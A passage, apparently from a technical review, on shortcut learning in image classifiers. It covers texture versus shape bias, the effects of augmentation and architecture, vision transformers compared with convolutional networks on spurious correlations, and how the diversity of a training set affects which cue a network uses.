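If ResNet-50 can learn either cue, something about ordinary ImageNet training must favour texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) first tested whether texture is easier for these networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on images with conflicting cues, using either the shapes or the textures as labels. One set consisted of large letters made of small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned it faster and from fewer examples.

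The researchers then tested the effect of random cropping, a standard step in ImageNet training. Each time a photograph comes up in training, the program cuts out a random part of it, sometimes as little as 8% of the area, and enlarges it. A small crop of a dog often contains fur but only a fragment of the outline, which makes shape a less reliable cue than texture. When the researchers always cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Shape bias also rose in the three other architectures they tried.

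Random changes to colour and sharpness had a further effect, because they make surface detail less reliable. In this table, each row adds one change to those above it:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
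| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Changes applied to more of the images | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as many passes | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The same architecture, trained on the same photographs, went from a clear preference for texture to a preference for shape, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by 5.5 points. Accuracy on sketches stopped improving once the shape bias reached about 49%, even though the bias continued to rise. A higher shape bias therefore doesn't guarantee that a network recognises more objects from their shape.

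Architecture had smaller effects. A ResNet-50 with its convolutions replaced by local attention, which weights nearby positions by their content, had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the matching convolutional network. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases between 14.9% and 36.7%.

The training objective also affected shape bias, but less than it first appeared. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, which uses no labels and teaches the network to match altered copies of the same photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for the ordinary supervised network. But SimCLR alters its training images heavily, and a supervised network trained with the same alterations reached 40.4%.

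Texture-biased networks also represented shape. Using linear probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers, Hermann and colleagues identified the shape in a cue-conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. Shape became harder to decode in the later layers, which produce the network's classification. Here too, the network represented a feature but gave it little weight.

### The texture in the background

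All these figures come from test images in which the texture fills the frame and the object takes up only part of it. If features that cover more pixels have more influence, as they did in Wolff and Wolff's artificial drawings, such images will overstate the preference for texture. In 2022, Wolff and Wolff tested this by altering the images of Geirhos and colleagues without changing the network, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

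First they masked the background, which left an object with the wrong texture on plain white. Then they shrank the masked object. Halving its height and width halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its textured area, so the balance shifts towards shape. The shares of all images in this table follow from the shape bias and from the proportion of images that the network classified by either cue:

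| Test images | Shape bias | Answered by shape | Answered by texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14.1% | 51.7% | 34.2% |
| Masked, then placed on a landscape | 55.2% | 32.5% | 26.3% | 41.2% |
| Masked, on white | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% | 33.7% |
| Masked and reduced to half size | 87.7% | 50.1% | 7.0% | 42.9% |
| Masked and reduced to quarter size | 89.1% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 57.3% |

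The mask alone tripled the share of images that the network classified by shape. A white background also makes the outline stand out, which could account for part of the increase. The landscape row partly controls for this, and in that row the network still classified more images by shape than by texture.

The 87.7% figure exaggerates how much the network's shape recognition improved, because halving the object's size raised the share of shape answers by only six points. Most of the increase in shape bias came from a drop in texture answers, and the network gave more answers that matched neither cue. When the object shrank to a quarter of its original size, the network recognised fewer shapes than before, but its shape bias still rose slightly. The formula ignores answers that match neither cue, so two networks with the same shape bias can differ greatly in how many shapes they recognise.

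Geirhos and colleagues had tried something similar by filling silhouettes with texture and leaving the background blank. Their networks still favoured texture, though less strongly. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, such as the edge of a leg that crosses the body. Style transfer preserves these contours, but filling a silhouette removes them.

### Removing one cue at a time

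In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that a cue can win a conflict test merely because it is conspicuous. They also object that a texture made of many small bottles or clocks still contains their shapes, so a "texture" answer may come from small shapes. Finally, they note that human participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

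Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a grid of 3 by 3 tiles and shuffled the tiles.
- To disrupt local shape, meaning contours and parts of objects, they shuffled a finer grid of 6 by 6 tiles.
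- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour. This smooths fine patterns but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version, for a fifth of a second, and chose from a list of written category names. The table gives accuracy on altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

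| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
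| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match 400 million images with their captions. The ResNet-50's modern training uses stronger augmentation than its basic training and makes six times as many passes through the data.

Shuffling the finer tiles leaves the texture inside each tile unchanged. If the basic ResNet-50 classified mainly by texture, it should have lost little accuracy, but it lost almost three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends on local shape, and that the original conflict test may have made this look like a dependence on texture.

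The table can't show that shape matters more than texture, however, because the alterations differ in strength. When the researchers measured how much of each cue survived, a 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape score, while a bilateral filter with almost the same settings left 52% of the texture score. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle. The columns are more useful for comparing networks and people on the same alteration. The gap between people and the basic ResNet-50 is largest for local shape.

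Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the tiles meet. To test their effect, the researchers copied the edges from an 8 by 8 shuffle onto intact photographs. The basic ResNet-50's score fell to 0.54 with the added edges alone and to 0.07 with the real shuffle. Part of its apparent dependence on local shape may be sensitivity to unfamiliar edges, although the added edges also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.91 with the added edges and 0.35 with the shuffle, so most of its drop came from the rearrangement of the tiles.

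Modern training again made a large difference, more than doubling the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when its local shapes were disrupted. Some modern augmentations, such as pasting a piece of one photograph into another, resemble tile shuffling, so these networks may simply have been trained on similarly disrupted images.

### Tissue samples and aerial photographs

Style transfer needs categories with recognisable shapes and textures, which is why earlier tests covered little beyond everyday objects. Suppression works on any image. Burgert and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50 networks trained on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 1 means accuracy on unaltered images:

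$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

On everyday photographs, shuffling hurt performance the most, while weakening texture or removing colour had little effect. The medical networks depended more on colour, which helps to identify skin lesions and stained tissue. Their results also varied more between datasets, and the chest X-rays in one dataset were already greyscale. On aerial images, weakening texture and removing colour both hurt performance substantially. Fields and residential areas have typical surface patterns but no standard outline.

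The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the researchers started most of the networks for everyday photographs from ImageNet weights but trained the medical and aerial networks from scratch. When they started the aerial networks from ImageNet weights too, the loss from weakening texture or removing colour shrank by up to 20%, but the overall differences between the fields remained.

Reliance on shape and texture also varies among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For 88% of them, accuracy fell more when the researchers disrupted local shape than when they weakened texture. The exceptions included zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall, which depended unusually little on local shape. These classes have distinctive surfaces or no fixed outline.

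### When only the outline is left

CLIP's results in the suppression test are close to people's, even for local shape. But a classifier that copes with broken contours can't necessarily recognise an object from its outline alone, and networks still do badly on silhouettes, which test this ability.

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in *iScience* comparing people with more than 200 networks. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, an article by the news agency dpa-AFX. Some images became black silhouettes, some showed only a texture, and others showed many small copies of an object, which preserved its inner details but destroyed the overall outline. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse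 than people when only the overall shape was available.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled outlines with small crosses. People still named the objects easily, but most networks failed, giving answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail" for a cat or a butterfly. Networks trained on images and text together were more like people overall, but lost that advantage when the global shape was disrupted or had to be judged alone. The press accounts report that people did better than networks, but not by how much.

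These findings are compatible with CLIP's good result on shuffled photographs. Shuffling leaves fur, eyes and many other local details intact, and a network that combines enough of them can classify the image without the outline. A silhouette removes all of these details and is also unlike most training photographs, so some of the networks' errors may come from unfamiliarity rather than an inability to process shape.

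Another experiment reduces this problem by comparing silhouettes only with other silhouettes. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) rearranged animal silhouettes, changing their overall configuration but keeping the local contours. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, describes two versions. In one, the top and bottom halves no longer line up. In the other, called "Frankenstein", the halves face in opposite directions but join to form a single figure. People did much worse on both than on intact silhouettes. Networks did about as well on the Frankenstein figures as on intact ones, which suggests that they relied on pieces of the contour. Training intended to make networks use the overall arrangement didn't fix this.

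Changes to local contours can also mislead a network while the overall shape stays the same. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) reported that networks performed below chance on silhouettes with tiny serrations along their edges, though they had classified the smooth versions correctly. People were unaffected, according to the summary in *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*.

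A network can therefore have a high shape bias and still recognize shape poorly. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested this with computer-generated objects that had the texture of another category. When the only shape cue was the outer contour, five leading networks classified by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%, which is a shape bias of about 56% by the usual formula. People identified the shape in 87% of trials. They were asked explicitly for the shape or the texture, while the networks gave a single set of probabilities. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because the human score for shape exceeds the networks' scores for shape and texture combined.

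### Shapes and textures as frequencies

The boundary between a texture and a small shape is partly a matter of definition. Researchers can also describe the same cues by spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness changes across the image. A mathematical operation called the Fourier transform splits an image into waves. Slow waves carry broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves carry fine detail such as hair. A frequency shortcut is a limited set of these waves that is enough to predict a class in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Researchers can look for one by removing all other frequencies from a photograph and checking whether the network still gives the same label.

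Burgert and colleagues used frequency to check their texture filters. They calculated the share of an image's energy that lies in the fast waves:

$$\frac{\sum_{(u,v)\in H} |\mathcal{F}(x)_{u,v}|^2}{\sum_{(u,v)} |\mathcal{F}(x)_{u,v}|^2}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}(x)_{u,v}$ is the strength of the wave with frequencies $u$ and $v$ in image $x$, and $H$ is the set of high frequencies. The bilateral filter reduced this share to 49% of its original value, and an ordinary blur to about 31%. Shuffling the tiles did not reduce it.

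High frequencies aren't the same as texture, because sharp outlines need them too. For example, the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylised images strongly preferred shape but was more sensitive to blur than the ordinary network. Its error score for out-of-focus images was 88.8, against 74.7 for the ordinary network. The researchers suggest that it relied on sharp edges, which are common in paintings. Describing cues by frequency can reveal this dependence, which the labels "shape" and "texture" don't capture, but it doesn't directly identify which object or part of the scene the frequencies come from.

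### What "texture bias" can still mean

"Texture bias" accurately describes how a ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training responds to images in which one object's texture covers the whole frame. The term is misleading for convolutional networks in general, because changing the training or the test images can reverse the preference. There is stronger evidence that networks, including those that count as shape-biased, make poor use of an object's overall configuration compared with human vision.

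Human behaviour is also a questionable standard for what a classifier should prefer. In the coloured-patch experiments of Malhotra and colleagues, people mostly followed shape even when an ideal statistical learner would have relied more on the patch. Their preference for shape evidently doesn't depend only on how predictive the cues are in the task. It may help them recognise everyday objects, whose outlines usually persist when the lighting or surface changes.

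Texture is not always a shortcut feature. Stripes help define a zebra, and the pattern of crops helps define a field in an aerial photograph. Relying on texture is a fault only when the texture stops predicting the label under the conditions in which people use the classifier, and a shape-bias score does not measure whether that happens.

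## How much does the backbone architecture decide?

Some experiments have found that transformers rely less on shortcuts than convolutional networks, others that they rely more, and one carefully matched comparison found no difference. Some preferences don't depend on the backbone. In the diagonal experiment, three very different architectures all relied most on colour. When the results differ, the networks usually also differ in pretraining, learning rate or size, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the architecture.

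### How the two designs combine information

Each filter in a convolutional network combines only neighbouring positions, often a 3 by 3 patch. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so their units cover more of the image. Many of these networks end by averaging over all positions. This design should make small repeated patterns, such as textures, easy to extract and absolute position harder. The location shortcut in the star and moon pictures would therefore not work for such a network.

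The patches of a vision transformer (ViT) are often 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 384 by 384 pixels gives 576 of them. The network turns each patch into a vector and usually adds a positional encoding, which marks where the patch came from. In each layer, every patch then collects information from all the others. The weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

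where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the layer computes from the two patches. A transformer can therefore relate a beak to a distant foot in its first layer, but it can relate two stretches of water just as easily. Location should also be easy to extract. Because nothing in the design favours neighbouring patches, the network has to learn from data which patches belong together.

### Birds and backgrounds

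In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) compared transformers with BiT, a family of convolutional networks based on ResNet. They took networks pretrained on either ImageNet-1k (the usual version, with 1.3 million images) or ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images by their count). They then fine-tuned the networks on Waterbirds, which means they continued training them on that dataset.

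| Backbone | Weights (millions) | Worst group, after ImageNet-21k | Worst group, after ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 86.1 | 89.3% | 44.6% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 | 85.5% | 46.7% |
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 | 71.7% | 41.8% |
| BiT ResNet-50, triple width | 211 | 80.5% | 60.3% |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 77.5% | 64.9% |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.1% | 63.5% |

The small transformer and the ordinary BiT ResNet-50 are similar in size. The transformer was 10 points ahead after pretraining on the larger dataset and 17 points behind after pretraining on the smaller one. The order also reversed on CelebA, where the task was to recognise grey hair and 80% of the grey-haired people were men. The transformer scored 91.5% and the ResNet 87.7% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, compared with 87.1% and 90.9% after ImageNet-1k.

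The researchers also pasted each bird onto a water background and a land background. When the base transformer labelled one version correctly, it gave the other the same label 93.9% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the largest BiT network. The two networks differed by only one point on this test, which measures the effect of the background more directly than worst-group accuracy, where they differed by almost nine points. The 11,788 pairs seem to include birds from the training set, which may have made both networks look more consistent than they are.

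Ghosal and colleagues attribute part of the transformers' robustness to attention across the whole image. When they allowed patches to attend only to nearby patches, worst-group accuracy fell steadily, and under the tightest limit the network failed completely on the smallest group. But they imposed the limit only at test time, on a network trained with unrestricted attention, so accuracy may have fallen simply because the limit disrupted the network's normal processing.

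The architectures differed more convincingly in how well they used rare examples. As the researchers removed waterbirds on land from the training set, the small transformer got worse more slowly than the BiT ResNet-50, which was close to chance once 90% of those images were gone.

The two families also had different fine-tuning settings, with a learning rate of 0.03 and 1,000 or 2,000 steps for the transformers, and 0.003 and 500 steps for BiT. The learning rate is the greater concern, because learning rate and weight decay greatly changed the CelebA results of Puli and colleagues. The number of steps probably matters less, because 500 steps of 512 images are about 53 passes through Waterbirds, and the small transformer's accuracy on minority images levelled off after about 50 passes. Neither setting easily explains why the ranking flipped, because the transformers had the same fine-tuning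 settings after both kinds of pretraining.

### Equal size and equal tuning

Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison while studying whether an attacker can find out which images a network was trained on. They chose eight backbones with 20 to 30 million weights, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and ran the same search over fine-tuning settings for each. The accuracies are averages of 16 runs on Waterbirds:

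| Backbone | Type | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 34.4% |
| BiT-S | convolutional | 42.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 47.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | convolutional | 51.9% |
| Hiera-T | transformer | 43.6% |
| ViT-S | transformer | 43.7% |
| DeiT3-S | transformer | 51.5% |
| Swin-T | transformer | 52.1% |

The best network of each type reached about 52%. Scores varied much more within a type than between these top networks. ViT-S and DeiT3-S share an architecture but had different pretraining recipes, and their scores differed by almost eight points. Swin-T had the highest score even though it computes attention only within small windows, which is evidence against the idea that robustness requires attention across the whole image.

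All these scores are low for Waterbirds, probably because the privacy test trains each network on half of the images, which would include about 28 waterbirds on land.

BiT beat the ImageNet-1k transformers by 17 points in the earlier comparison, which Zhang and colleagues consider unfair because the transformers were pretrained with much heavier augmentation. But that difference can't explain BiT's lead, since heavier augmentation should have helped the transformers. In the newer experiment, BiT scored 21 points lower and DeiT about five points higher, which reversed their order even though the pretraining dataset was the same. The ranking evidently depends on the fine-tuning settings, the number of training images, or both.

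An older experiment matched the training recipe as well. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that Bai and colleagues (2021) trained DeiT-S, a transformer, and ResNet-50 with the same optimiser and augmentation. The two were equally vulnerable to adversarial changes, which alter pixels to cause errors, but the transformer did better on corrupted photographs, unusual photographs and Stylized-ImageNet. This suggests that architecture itself has some effect on OOD accuracy, but none of these tests used a shortcut that had predicted the label during training.

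### Planted patches and watermarks

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, got the opposite result from the ImageNet-21k comparison. They put a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels in every training image of MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers), at a location that depended on the class. Fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers all classified new images almost perfectly with the patch and much less accurately without it. On all four datasets, accuracy fell most for transformers and least for convolutional networks. A higher learning rate and longer training both made the drop larger.

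The researchers also trained a generator to reconstruct the training images from each classifier. The reconstructions from convolutional networks had coherent shapes, while those from transformers were distorted and dominated by the patches. This fits the accuracy results, but the generator may work less well with transformers for other reasons.

A follow-up by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, added shortcuts based on brightness. Transformers almost entirely ignored the real content of the images, especially without positional encodings. Convolutional networks trained at low learning rates were less likely to rely entirely on the shortcut.

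The result for missing positional encodings is surprising if the shortcut is a location, because those encodings mark location. A plausible explanation is that a transformer without them receives an unordered collection of patches. It can still detect the brightness of a patch, but it has little information about how the parts of a digit or a shoe fit together. Removing the encodings would then make the core feature less available and leave the brightness cue as available as before.

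The white patch may also give convolutional networks an advantage, because they are less suited to detecting absolute position. A network that cannot easily extract the planted cue will appear robust in this test, but it might still rely on a texture or a background. Suhail and Sethi do not report the sizes of their networks, so the networks may have differed in size as well as architecture.

Tsoy and Konstantinov planted a different cue and found no general weakness in transformers. They blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph and made it match the label in more than 99% of the training images. They applied equally strong shortcuts to Waterbirds and CelebA. All four backbones started from ImageNet weights. The table gives the error on clean test images, first after clean training and then after training with the shortcut:

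| Backbone | CIFAR-10 with watermark | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (transformer) | 3.4% → 17.5% | 2.0% → 19.9% | 5.8% → 20.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3% → 25.3% | 2.1% → 18.2% | 5.9% → 19.4% |
| VGG-11 | 7.2% → 52.4% | 2.5% → 25.3% | 6.0% → 21.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9% → 11.6% | 0.8% → 10.9% | 5.8% → 20.8% |

In the watermark column, the networks that did best after clean training also did best after training with the shortcut. On CelebA, where all four were about equally good at the clean task, the shortcut hurt them about equally. How well a backbone recognises the core feature therefore seems to matter more than whether it is a transformer. This would also explain why transformers do badly on planted shortcuts when they have had little or no pretraining. But ConvNeXt-T has several times as many weights as DeiT-Ti, so its lead may come partly from size.

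None of these experiments both tests a trained-in shortcut and is known to hold everything else fixed:

| Comparison | Same for both types | Different or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | pretraining images; size, for one pair | pretraining recipe, learning rate, number of steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | pretraining images, size, search over fine-tuning settings | pretraining recipe, including augmentation |
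| Bai and colleagues | size, augmentation, optimiser | no planted shortcut |
| Suhail and Sethi | training images and shortcut | size |
| Tsoy and Konstantinov | fine-tuning images, shortcut, optimiser | size, pretraining recipe |

### Camera traces and self-supervised backbones

Many current backbones learn without labels, which is called self-supervised training. Two networks in the equal-tuning comparison, ConvNeXtV2-T and Hiera-T, first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. ConvNeXtV2-T scored highest among the convolutional networks, but Hiera-T scored lowest among the transformers, so this kind of pretraining does not guarantee robustness.

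Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in a photograph. They classified each test image by its nearest neighbours, the training images to which the backbone gives the most similar vectors. In one condition, the training images of the correct class had the same JPEG compression as the test image and the other classes had a different one. In the other condition, only the wrong classes shared its compression. The difference in accuracy measures how strongly the traces interfere with recognition:

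$$\Delta = |A_{\text{correct class shares}} - A_{\text{wrong classes share}}|$$

In tests of one convolutional network (ConvNeXt) and three transformers, all four were more sensitive after pretraining on ImageNet-21k than on ImageNet-1k.

The self-supervised transformer DINOv2 was among the least sensitive backbones in earlier tests. Stojnić and colleagues found a likely reason when they trained a ResNet-50 with labels and DINOv2's augmentations (random colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion). Adding these augmentations greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to both compression and camera traces. DINOv2's robustness may therefore come more from its augmentations than from its architecture or the lack of labels. Augmentation also accounted for SimCLR's higher shape bias.

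### Which layers pick up the shortcut

The backbone also affects where in the network a shortcut enters. To measure this layer by layer, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks and trained a clean and a skewed copy in parallel. The copies shared some blocks, which learned from only clean or only skewed images, and the remaining blocks adapted to those shared blocks throughout training.

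If the early blocks encode the shortcut, training them on clean images should remove much of the extra error from the shortcut. If the core feature survives up to the last layer, training only that layer on clean images should also remove much of this error. The table shows the percentage of the extra error that each change removed. The values for the first three blocks are sums of the paper's single-block figures.

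| Backbone | First three blocks clean: watermark / Waterbirds / CelebA | Last layer clean: watermark / Waterbirds / CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 81 / 51 / 16 | 81 / 69 / 85 |
| ResNet-18 | 39 / 37 / 7 | 76 / 67 / 80 |
| VGG-11 | 19 / 33 / 13 | 76 / 67 / 67 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30 / 25 / 5 | 81 / 80 / 88 |

The transformer encoded the watermark much earlier than the convolutional networks did, perhaps because its first layers can combine all the patches the watermark covers. Every backbone encoded gender in CelebA late, mostly in the fifth block. The rule that shallow layers encode the shortcut therefore fits a simple watermark better than a feature that takes many layers to compute.

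Core feature forgetting in the last layer means that the layer's input still contains the feature, but the layer gives it too little weight. This is why training that layer on clean images removed at least two thirds of the extra error. Most of the remaining extra error came from the block just before the last layer, which lost some of the information.

The architecture explained 26% of the variation in where networks encoded the shortcut, while the dataset explained 46%. It explained only 9% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% for the optimiser. The measurements helped predict which layers would respond to a different learning rate or to freezing, so the best layers to change depend on both the dataset and the backbone.

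### Activation functions as a control on simplicity bias

Transformers and convolutional networks share many components, and some of these affect simplicity bias directly. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave networks random weights and measured how complex their functions were before any training. One of their measures splits the function into waves and averages the frequencies, weighted by the strength $\tilde{f}(k)$ of each wave:

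$$C(f) = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde{f}(k)}{\sum_k \tilde{f}(k)}$$

Researchers have found that ReLU and similar activation functions, small weights, layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's activations) and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) lead to simpler functions. Other activation functions, large weights, greater depth and multiplying activations together lead to more complex ones. Width makes no difference. Transformers contain attention, which multiplies activations and so favours complex functions, but also layer normalisation and residual connections, which favour simple ones. The backbone alone therefore doesn't determine how strong the simplicity bias is.

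Untrained ReLU networks stayed simple at any depth, but Hermann and colleagues found more shortcut bias in deeper networks. The complexity of the untrained network therefore can't be the only thing that affects shortcut bias.

To test the effect on shortcuts, Teney and colleagues placed a band of colour next to a handwritten digit. The network had to output a number that was proportional to both the digit's value and the intensity of the colour. They multiplied the input of each activation function $\phi$ by a constant $\alpha$:

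$$x \leftarrow \phi(\alpha(Wx + b))$$

With ReLU, changing $\alpha$ only rescales the output. With tanh, a larger $\alpha$ makes each unit switch more abruptly, which allows more complex functions. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations relied on colour when $\alpha$ was small, learned the digit best at an intermediate value, and did worse at larger values. A stronger preference for complexity therefore helps only until the preferred complexity matches that of the core feature.

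Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, optimized the activation function. An inner loop trained a fully connected network from new random weights with the function fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the function to reduce the error on validation images. The researchers applied this to images that each joined a digit to a photograph, like those of Shah and colleagues. With ReLU, the network again relied on the digits. When the outer loop used validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, the resulting function shifted the network towards the photographs.

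The shift was incomplete. The network was less accurate on photographs than one trained on photographs alone, and with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits, so the order and duration of learning matter as well as the architecture. The method also needs validation images in which the shortcut fails, so someone has to know about the shortcut beforehand. For ordinary image classification, the program found functions very similar to GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, and they improved accuracy only slightly. Replacing the activation function might therefore reduce one shortcut but also weaken a simplicity bias that otherwise suits images well. Both shortcut experiments used small fully connected networks, and it is unclear whether the effect would be as large in a pretrained transformer or ConvNeXt.

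## Does a larger or more varied training set remove the preference?

A larger training set reduces a network's reliance on a shortcut mainly if some of the extra images show the shortcut with a class it doesn't usually appear with. Transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k did much better on Waterbirds than those pretrained on ImageNet-1k, but ImageNet-21k has both more images and more classes, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

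### More images, more variation, more counterexamples

A "more diverse" training set can mean three things. It may have more images of the same kind, or more variation in features that have nothing to do with the label, such as the weather or the type of lake. Or it may have more counterexamples, which are images where the shortcut and the label disagree. Only counterexamples directly lower the shortcut's predictivity, as the Waterbirds counts illustrate:

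| Change to the Waterbirds training set | Background matches bird | Background conflicts | Predictivity of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,555 | 240 | 95.0% |
| Ten times as many images of the same kind | 45,550 | 2,400 | 95.0% |
| A different lake, shore or forest in every image | 4,555 | 240 | 95.0% |
| 240 more counterexamples | 4,555 | 480 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 more counterexamples | 4,555 | 1,240 | 78.6% |
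| 4,315 more counterexamples | 4,555 | 4,555 | 50.0% |

In the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues, worst-group accuracy was much higher when the background matched the bird only half of the time.

More images of the same kind can still help indirectly, because they give the network more exceptions to memorise. In the earlier linear example, where five of 100 images conflicted with the shortcut, memorising each exception added about 0.013 to the squared length of the weight vector. With 2,000 images and 100 exceptions, memorising them all would add about 1.3, while using only the core feature requires a squared length of 1. The core feature then gives the shorter weight vector, even though the shortcut is as predictive as before. However, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to use core features also grew with the number of images, so the net effect of size is hard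 to predict.

Variation can make a shortcut harder to use. If every waterbird sat on the same lake, a network could recognise the lake from a patch of colour, but if the water ranges from surf to weed-covered ponds, it has to learn something more complicated. The one-pixel shortcut lost most of its effect when the pixel's position varied. But variation in the birds themselves makes the core feature harder to learn, so the effect depends on which feature varies.

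### Cars from unfamiliar angles

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) varied the combinations in a training set but kept the number of images constant. Their Biased-Cars dataset contains realistic computer-generated street scenes with five car models and five ranges of viewing angle, giving 25 combinations. They held out five combinations for testing, one for each car model and each range of angles, and trained networks on images from some of the other 20. A network might be trained only on front views of a Ford Thunderbird and then tested on side views.

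Every model and every angle appeared equally often. If each model appears at $k$ angles in the training set, each angle also appears with $k$ models, so a rule that uses only the angle names the right model $1/k$ of the time. With 3,400 training images, the design works out as follows:

| Combinations in training | Images per combination | Predictivity of the angle for the car model |
|---|---|---|
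| 5 | 680 | 100% |
| 10 | 340 | 50% |
| 15 | 227 | 33% |
| 20 | 170 | 25% |

Networks trained on more combinations did better on the held-out ones, although they saw fewer images of each. The researchers scored the networks by the geometric mean of their accuracies on car model and angle. This score rose consistently, though the separate accuracies sometimes did not. The pattern was the same for photographs of toy vehicles and handwritten digits at different positions or sizes. It also held when the researchers added the angles closest to the held-out ones first and more distant ones later, so the gain did not come from training on increasingly similar views.

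As the number of combinations of car and angle seen in training grew, accuracy on new images of those combinations fell. Madan and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of images in each class. Losing a shortcut would also lower accuracy, because the angle no longer helps to identify the car. A network trained on the less varied set would therefore have scored higher on an ordinary i.i.d. test.

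The researchers also looked for units in the last convolutional layer that respond to one car model at every angle. For each unit, they averaged its activation over the images of each combination and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. If $\hat{a}$ is the average for the unit's preferred model and $\bar{a}$ the average for the other models, then the unit's selectivity $S$, invariance $I$ and specialisation $\Gamma$ are

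$$S = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S\,I}$$

where $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are the unit's highest and lowest activations for its preferred model across the angles. A unit with $\hat{a} = 0.8$ and $\bar{a} = 0.2$ has a selectivity of 0.6. If its activation for the preferred model varies between 0.7 and 0.9, its invariance is 0.8 and its specialisation 0.69. Specialisation rose with the number of combinations, in parallel with accuracy on the held-out ones. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not change the units to see whether accuracy followed.

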